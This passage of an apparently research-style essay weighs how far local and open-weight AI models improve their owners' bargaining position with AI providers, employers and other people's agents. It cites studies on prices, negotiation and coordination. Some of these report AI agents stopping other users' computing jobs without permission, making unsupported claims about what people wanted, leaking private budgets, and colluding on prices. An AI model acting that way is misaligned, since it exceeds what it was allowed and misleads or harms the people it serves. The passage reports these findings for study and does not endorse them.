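Running a model at home doesn't guarantee privacy either. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines how local AI software handles a prompt, which passes through the code that loads the model, the computer's memory, stored records and sometimes an interface that several programs share. Confidentiality depends on all of these parts, so a badly configured program could expose the critic's drafts to someone else even though no AI company received them.

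### Working offline and answering quickly

Some people need a model that works without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. Prakash has been testing a Linux program that turns speech into text without sending the recording anywhere. Small models are good enough for both jobs.

This demand will probably last, but phone makers can meet much of it. If a phone's built-in model can transcribe speech on a train, the phone's owner has little reason to install another. The owner would then have a local model but little control over it.

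Speed is a weaker reason to use a local model. A local model can answer a short request sooner because the request doesn't have to travel to a data centre and back. But small models often need to reason for a long time to answer a difficult question correctly. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on getting better answers from small models, says a wait of more than a minute is too long for a doctor between patients or an assistant on a live call. A larger model in a data centre may not need to reason for as long.

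### Steady heavy use

*Ditching the cloud for local AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes using two small PCs to process millions of tokens a day and avoid hosts' fees. Work like this suits a local model because it keeps the machine busy and much of it isn't very hard. Dhruv Amin, whose company makes tools for building apps, told Gillin that businesses using frontier models for everything are "chartering a jet to cross the street".

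The expensive part of a job can also be one of the easier parts. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) studied an AI system that controls a home. The step that operated the devices made up about 81% of the bill with either of two hosted models, because every request included the full list of things the system could control. A mid-sized local model could do that step, so the household could run it on its own computer, avoid most of the hosted bill, and still use a stronger model for planning.

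Subsidised subscriptions weaken this reason for as long as they last. According to the *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, a heavy user on a $200-a-month plan could get Claude usage that would have cost over $1,000 at Anthropic's developer prices. If the mechanic's $5,100 Mac could do the same work, then ignoring electricity, it would pay for itself in about five months if it replaced $1,000 of monthly spending, but would take more than two years if it replaced the $200 plan. For the critic, who pays $20 a month, it would take 21 years.

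A provider can withdraw such a subsidy at short notice. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people use their subscriptions with OpenClaw and other outside tools, so heavy users had to pay by the token. Ackerman has noticed a less obvious form of the same change, where a subscription stays the same price but includes less use.

Even then, people don't necessarily move to a local model. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* recommends replacing a closed model with a hosted open-weight model for anyone who wants their agent working again as quickly as possible, and with llama.cpp at home for people who want privacy, full control and no per-request charges. For heavy users, a local model has to cost less than the cheapest hosted open-weight model as well as less than Claude. High memory prices make this harder.

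### Refusals and forced updates

Members of r/LocalLLaMA disliked being refused help and having hosted services change without their consent. Hugging Face was also refused help when it investigated its break-in. Researchers have a particular reason to worry about hosted services changing.

*Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model interviews people for social research. If a provider updates the model halfway through a study, later participants talk to a slightly different interviewer, and the researchers may mistake the effect of the change for a difference between people. With a local copy, researchers can use the same model for every participant, repeat the study years later and share it with other teams.

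Most people care much less about keeping exactly the same model. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research which found that users of open models often move to the newest one as soon as it outperforms the previous one. They may still want to choose when they switch, but a host that offers several fixed versions could give them much of that choice. Hosts can also offer models that refuse less, as Maple does with DeepSeek. A provider could therefore win many of these users back by keeping old versions available and refusing fewer harmless requests.

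### Distrust and legal duties

Distrust of AI companies is real but doesn't seem to determine what most people use. Mozilla reports a SlashData finding that 31% of buyers prioritised licensing terms and 26% prioritised ownership. But in Amplify's survey, engineers ranked quality first, and only 5% said a model being open or closed was a primary concern. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists control and privacy among the attractions of open models, but attributes a significant share of their growth to good performance at a lower price. If closed models became much cheaper, some of those customers would probably return to them.

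Distrust may also fade between incidents. The reactions to losing GPT-4o and Fable 5 don't show how many people were still running their own model six months later.

Legal duties should sustain demand for longer, because a hospital must obey the law even when a cheaper service is available. *HARISSA* points to European limits on sending health data outside the EU. It also cites American Bar Association guidance that lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what people enter. *Can AI interview?* adds that researchers who send personal data to a commercial provider need a formal agreement on how it will handle the data, and that large providers may not offer the necessary guarantees.

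Few of these rules require lawyers to run a model on a computer in their own office. A European host can keep health data inside the EU, and a host can promise that its tools won't learn from clients' information, which is the concern of the Bar Association's guidance. Mozilla reports that closed providers usually include compliance with American health-privacy rules and an option to keep no data, whereas people who run open models have to arrange these themselves. This may partly explain why 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models. Legal duties can therefore lead customers to choose a closed provider that has the necessary compliance paperwork.

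### What would show that demand will last

Demand for local models will probably last if most of the following turn out to be true over the next two years. The thresholds are rough but checkable.

- Ollama or a similar company counts the people who run models on their own machines separately from its cloud customers, and at least half of new users are still running one after six months.
- The extra cost of a faster computer with 128 GB of memory falls from $2,600 to below $960, which is what a $20 subscription costs over four years.
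- Heavy users save money at home compared with the cheapest reliable host of the same open-weight model, even after subsidies for closed models end.
- Most people who try a private host such as Maple still use a local model for their most sensitive work.
- Regulators or professional bodies decide that some records mustn't go even to a host that can't read them. If they approve such hosts instead, much of the legal demand will probably move there.
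- In a trial with people who aren't developers, most can install a local agent without help, and at least a third still use it every week after three months.
- The number of people running local models rises when a provider withdraws a popular model, and is still higher six months later.
- Many owners of phones with a free built-in model install another one that they can keep or replace when they like.

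## How much a local model improves a person's bargaining position

Plenty of people run a local model for privacy or because they like to experiment, and never bargain with anyone over it. Under Drago and Laine's plan, a local model would also help its owner get better terms. How much it can help depends on whether the owner is dealing with an AI provider, an employer or somebody else's agent.

### With an AI provider

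The earlier examples of the critic's subscription all follow one rule:

highest price = value of hosted model − (value of local model − cost of running it)

If a hosted model is worth $100 a month to a user, and her local model is worth $70 but costs $10 to run, the provider can charge her up to $40 before the local model becomes the better deal. If the hosted model improves until it is worth $200 to her, that limit rises to $140. She keeps at least $60 of value in both cases, but the provider can take the whole value of the improvement by raising its price.

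The provider usually can't charge that much, because she can also switch to other services. If a second closed provider sells her a model worth $95 for $20, she would keep $75 by switching, so the first provider can charge at most $25. Deleting her local model would then not change the price. A host that sells an open-weight model worth $90 for $5 would lower the limit to $15. For most people, one of these services is probably a better alternative than a model on their own machine. The local model affects the price mainly if the other services disappear or all become expensive at once.

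The same limit applies to quality. If the critic pays $20 when the limit is $40, the provider can make its service up to $20 a month worse for her before she leaves, for instance by refusing more requests or cutting how much she can use.

Some of a provider's customers have better alternatives than others. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a theoretical model in which people who value AI least move to a cheap open model, people who value it most stay with the premium one, and the provider's best response is to cut prices for those in between. A lawyer who saves hours with the best model might therefore gain little from open models, even though they lower the price for people who value AI less.

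Providers may cut prices even if nobody switches to a local model. Alderson compares open weights to generic medicines, which push down the price of older drugs and leave drug companies to make their money on new ones. He says he would pay ten times today's prices for AI "without thinking twice", so a provider without competition could charge customers like him much more.

### What has happened to prices

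According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by roughly two thirds a year. Open weights could have caused this, but so could cheaper hardware, better software or competition among closed providers.

Part of the fall in prices came before open models had caught up. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, records that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November and $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024. On Epoch AI's index, an open model first caught up that July. Cloutier and colleagues date this to December, when DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o. OpenAI may have cut its prices partly because it expected such competition, but it already had other reasons to cut them, since it faced closed rivals and had cheaper ways to run its models.

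Open models probably mattered more after that. DeepSeek-V2 appeared in May 2024 at 14 cents per million input tokens, and two months later OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini at 15 cents. Du's statistical test finds the sharpest break in the price trend on 1 May 2024, which he attributes to competition. But OpenAI also released GPT-4o that month, and only 16 of the 60 prices in the test predate the break, so the test can't separate the effect of open models from that of OpenAI's own price cuts.

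OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released its rival, R1, at 55 cents. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, though DeepSeek might also have had a cheaper design or sold at a loss. OpenAI still charged $10 for its next major reasoning model, o3, so competition from R1 evidently didn't force it to come close to matching DeepSeek's price.

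Du finds little steady decline in the prices of flagship models. His definition of a flagship, a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, somewhat exaggerates this result because any model whose price fell to $5 or less would drop out of the group. Still, the finding fits the theory that open models give the least help to customers who want the best model.

Cheaper chips don't seem to explain much of the fall in costs. Du attributes all of it to software and model design, and calculates that hardware made a slightly negative contribution. His method attributes to software whatever the other factors leave unexplained, so the split is rough. More recently, hardware has become more expensive. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that the price of the memory used in AI chips had risen more than sixfold in six months, and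 that some cloud companies had raised their AI prices by as much as 463%. DeepSeek was cutting its prices at the time.

The best evidence that open models push closed prices down comes from summer 2026. On 30 July, DeepSeek launched the official paid service for its open-weight V4 Flash. The same day, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* (Lv, 2026). A week later, OpenAI gave its free users unlimited text chats with Luna. This is only one case, and OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic, but falling costs are unlikely to explain an 80% cut in one day.

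DeepSeek then raised its own prices on 16 August. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, gives the new rates per million output tokens:

| Model | Before | Off-peak | Peak hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

At peak hours, Luna was now cheaper than the open-weight model that had probably helped lower Luna's price. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) calls the increase a break from a long price war among Chinese developers. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and Lv explains that at the old prices, losses had grown with use.

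Customers can move to other hosts of the same model, but those hosts need chips too, so competition among them can't keep the price below running costs for long. Even after the price rise, V4-Pro cost less than a twelfth of the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

Running V4-Pro at home is hardly an alternative. Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that its weights take up 893 GB, so the mechanic would need two of the $22,299 Mac Studios to hold them. For the same money, she could buy about 11 billion output tokens at the new peak price. Running nonstop at 30 tokens a second, the two machines would take 12 years to produce that many.

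### Savings that customers turned down

Many customers have been slow to use cheap open models, even though these seem to be a good alternative. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and use on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science and cost about a sixth as much. Yet closed models processed 80% of the tokens and earned more than 95% of the revenue.

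Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model even though an open one scored higher on benchmarks and cost less. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost 18 cents per million tokens instead of $2, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. They calculated that moving customers to the better open model in every such case would have cut total spending by about 71%. If the same percentage applied across a market estimated at $35.1 billion, customers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

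That total is very uncertain, because OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market. The calculation also treats a benchmark score as a full measure of quality, which it isn't. Nagle and Yue say customers may have had reasons that their data don't cover, such as the trouble of switching, trust in a familiar company or reluctance to use Chinese models. A comparison of open and closed models in Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, suggests another reason: many businesses want to switch, but open models aren't good enough at unfamiliar tasks.

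Paying more can also make sense when the user's time is valuable. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted programming costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. For a programmer whose time is worth $60 an hour, the American model is worth the extra money if it saves her ten minutes in that hour. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that even very large price differences don't shift all demand to cheaper models, and concludes that closed providers can still charge high prices for critical work.

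Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models didn't exist and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5% of OpenRouter's revenue, partly because few people used open models then and partly because companies such as Google sell cheap closed ones.

The calculation holds closed models' prices fixed, so it leaves out any price increases that closed providers would have made without open competition. It therefore doesn't show that open weights gave customers little leverage. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do hold those prices down, though their data can't prove it. Researchers could test this by comparing closed models that an open model has just matched with similar ones that no open model has matched yet. If open weights create leverage, prices should fall faster for the matched models.

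Customers may also have more leverage now than in 2025, since open models have taken a much larger share of OpenRouter's traffic. Providers have more reason to fear losing a customer when they can see others leaving. However, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) find in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that although firms increasingly try several models, most still concentrate their use on one.

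### With an employer

When an employee asks for higher pay, what matters is how much worse off the employer would be without her. If she brings her own AI to the job and pays for it herself, then

highest wage = output with her − (output of AI alone − cost of that AI)

Suppose the mechanic works for the chain and produces diagnoses worth $150 an hour with her AI. The chain's AI could produce $140 worth an hour without her, at a cost of $20. The chain would keep $120 an hour if it replaced her, so it will pay her at most $30. If a private model trained on her own notes raises her output to $200 an hour, the chain will pay her up to $80.

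An ordinary open-weight model doesn't have this effect, because the chain can download it too. If the model lowers the cost of AI from $20 to $5 an hour for both of them, the chain would keep $135 without her, so the most it would pay her for the original $150 of work falls to $15. She also saves $15 an hour on her own AI, which leaves her no better or worse off than before.

Her private model raises her wage only as long as the chain can't train an equally good one on her records. If the chain does so and its own AI's output rises to $190 an hour, the most it would pay her falls back to $30. Her maximum wage also falls if AI lowers the price customers pay for diagnoses. At half the price, she would produce $100 worth an hour and the chain's AI alone would produce $70 worth, so the chain would pay her at most $50.

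She won't accept a wage lower than what she could earn elsewhere. If she can make $25 an hour working for herself, the chain has to pay at least that to keep her. Even a model that everyone has might help here, as Goldfarb argued, by letting her run a garage without the chain's accountants and marketing staff. But she would then have to compete with the chain for customers, and accounting and marketing are the tasks where its stronger models and many copies help it most.

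There is much less evidence about wages than about the price of AI. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a Stanford study of American workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs fell by 16%, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The researchers attribute the fall to AI, but another study, led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, casts doubt on this because of when hiring for such jobs began to weaken.

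If AI did cause the fall, the pattern fits the wage formula, since experienced workers have more knowledge that the employer's AI lacks. But the figures cover jobs rather than pay, and they don't separate workers who had their own models from those who didn't. They offer some evidence that scarce knowledge protects people, but none that putting it into a personal model raises their wages.

Access to AI is too common to give most workers an advantage by itself. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024. Employers still spend little on AI compared with wages. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or about a dollar per working hour. The average includes many employees whose work hardly involves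 AI, so it doesn't show what replacing one employee would cost. But it suggests that most firms aren't yet paying for anything like the chain's $20-an-hour system.

Freelancers would be the easiest to study, because they set their own prices and can use whatever model they like. Researchers could randomly assign each freelancer either a good general model or the same model tuned to their own work, then compare what the two groups earn over a year. The test should run long enough for customers to try copying the personal models.

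### When one agent is stronger

If the mechanic sends an agent to buy parts, the agent's skill directly affects the price. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested how much a weak agent costs its owner by having pairs of AI models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and instructions to get the lowest possible price.

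Zhu and colleagues measured the losses across 39 negotiations in which every pair of models reached a deal. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared each result with the result when R1 bargained against itself.

| Weaker model | Extra paid when it buys from R1 | Lower price when it sells to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

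Buyers with weak agents lost little in percentage terms, though 2% of a house's price is a lot of money. Sellers with weak agents lost much more. These figures compare sale prices, so the sellers' percentage loss in profit was larger still. If the mechanic paid $800 for a gearbox she would normally sell for $1,000, a 14% lower price would cut her profit from $200 to $60.

Weak agents also made mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to exceed its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for R1. Several models told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. Some then paid more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also bargained less hard, so the critic might do better by giving her agent a low spending limit.

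Within one model family, larger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. Zhu and colleagues warn that shoppers with small models on their own devices could lose steadily to merchants with large models in data centres. The models in the study are old, and today's home models are much better than GPT-3.5, but merchants' models have improved too. The negotiations were also simulated, with nobody's own money at risk.

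In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, the employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then traded without asking for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times and carried out the deals from one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

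In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead of Opus. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so using Opus earned a seller around 13% more and saved a buyer around 12%. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

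Buyers lost a much larger share here than in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, possibly because second-hand goods have no retail price for an agent to compare an offer with. A weak agent might therefore do the least harm when buying standard parts from a catalogue, and the most when selling something unusual, such as the mechanic's advice.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is a problem for the idea that people will switch to a better agent when theirs serves them badly, because they would first have to notice that it does.

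Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its results, which suggests that a few good instructions may not make up for a weaker model. However, the experiment was small, and the participants were colleagues who may not have wanted to exploit each other. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model that did better.

Personalisation might also have helped agents choose what to buy. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A personal model with access to his purchase history could have avoided that, even if it was worse at haggling. So an owner might want her personal model to choose the item and a stronger hosted model to negotiate the price, although she would then have to tell the host how much she was willing to pay.

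Even a strong agent can't get a good price if every seller charges too much. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had AI agents set prices in simulated markets with only a few sellers. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions strongly affected how high they set prices. If the mechanic's suppliers used such agents, her own agent could threaten to buy elsewhere, but the other suppliers would be expensive too.

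### Separate agents and a shared one

Agents can also do badly when nobody is trying to beat anyone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each person had a separate agent with groups in which one coordinator agent served everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge their code before a deadline, patients seeking urgent appointments, and friends arranging a group order or trip. People's requests partly conflicted, but a sensible compromise was always available.

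The separate agents did worse overall in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, agents using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't, compared with 64% for a single coordinator. Larger groups had more agents that did nothing. In groups using Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% with four people to 10% with sixteen.

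In the group orders, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order nearly always received the request, but in roughly a third to a half of cases it finished before reading it. Agents also changed each other's choices and made unsupported claims about what people wanted.

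In the computing experiment, agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The groups with interference often scored higher, because stopping a minor job freed computing power for an important one. That higher group score might not matter to a person whose job was stopped.

These results don't mean that everyone should share one agent. The coordinator in the experiment served all its users honestly, but a real one would have an owner who could favour paying customers or shut others out. Paliskara and colleagues mainly measured how well the group did, so a person with a separate agent could still get more for herself.

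Many of the failures also had simple fixes that let people keep their own agents. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients promptly and act on information from relatives raised success with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders, 73% of the runs that had failed with Opus 5 succeeded when a rule stopped an agent from paying until it had read its messages, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the rule. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let groups of four and eight beat the coordinator, but groups of sixteen still fell short.

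Someone would have to write such rules and get everybody's agents to follow them. Friends who use the same booking service could leave that to the service, but it would be harder for a thousand mechanics who had each set up a different local model at home.

### Bargaining together

A group can have much more leverage than its members have separately. Suppose the chain wants to train a diagnostic model on the records of 1,000 independent mechanics, and a model trained on all of them would be worth $1 million to it. The first few sets of records teach the model most, and later ones add less and less:

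value = $1,000,000 × (number of sets / 1,000)^0.1

The exponent is invented, but records that overlap a lot would produce a similar pattern. The table shows what the chain loses when some of the mechanics refuse to sell.

| Mechanics who refuse | Loss to the chain | Loss for each who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 500 | $67,000 | $134 |
| 900 | $206,000 | $229 |
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

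A mechanic bargaining alone can get at most $100, because the chain hardly needs her records once it has everyone else's. If all 1,000 mechanics refuse together, they can ask for up to $1,000 each. But most of that leverage depends on nearly everyone taking part. The chain could break the boycott by offering 100 mechanics $500 each, or $50,000 in total. Their records would give it a model worth about $794,000, and the other 900 mechanics would have little left to bargain with.

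Each mechanic therefore has a reason to accept an early offer, which is part of why Kulveit expects large organisations to coordinate better than individuals. A local model doesn't remove that temptation. It keeps her records from a provider, but it doesn't show her who else has similar records or whether they have already sold them. A provider may also have already trained its models on records she gave it years ago, in which case withholding them now would achieve little.

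Data is also hard to price. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) argues that the market mechanisms that work for ordinary inputs such as labour work poorly for data. A buyer can't easily tell what the mechanic's notes are worth before training on them, and once it has copied them, it doesn't need to buy them again. The law can be an obstacle too. In the United States, employees may bargain through a union, but self-employed people who agree on a price generally risk breaking competition law.

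Collective control is easier when the data is scarce and an organisation already looks after it. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It licenses the recordings so that they stay with the communities that provided them. A company that wants good recordings of the language has few other sources, whereas one that wants notes about Volvos can ask thousands of garages.

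The mechanics could copy some of this by forming a cooperative to hold their records before any buyer approached them. Their agents could find members and arrange the kind of conditional agreement described earlier. The experiments on group orders suggest adding a check that every agent has received the final terms before any can commit.

A cooperative could also bargain with AI providers. A hundred garages could split the cost of renting a server and run a large open-weight model on it, which would give each of them a much better alternative than a small model of its own. If their provider doubled its price, they could all switch to the shared model on the same day. Without open weights, they could still leave together, but they would have to move to another company's service and accept whatever terms it offered.
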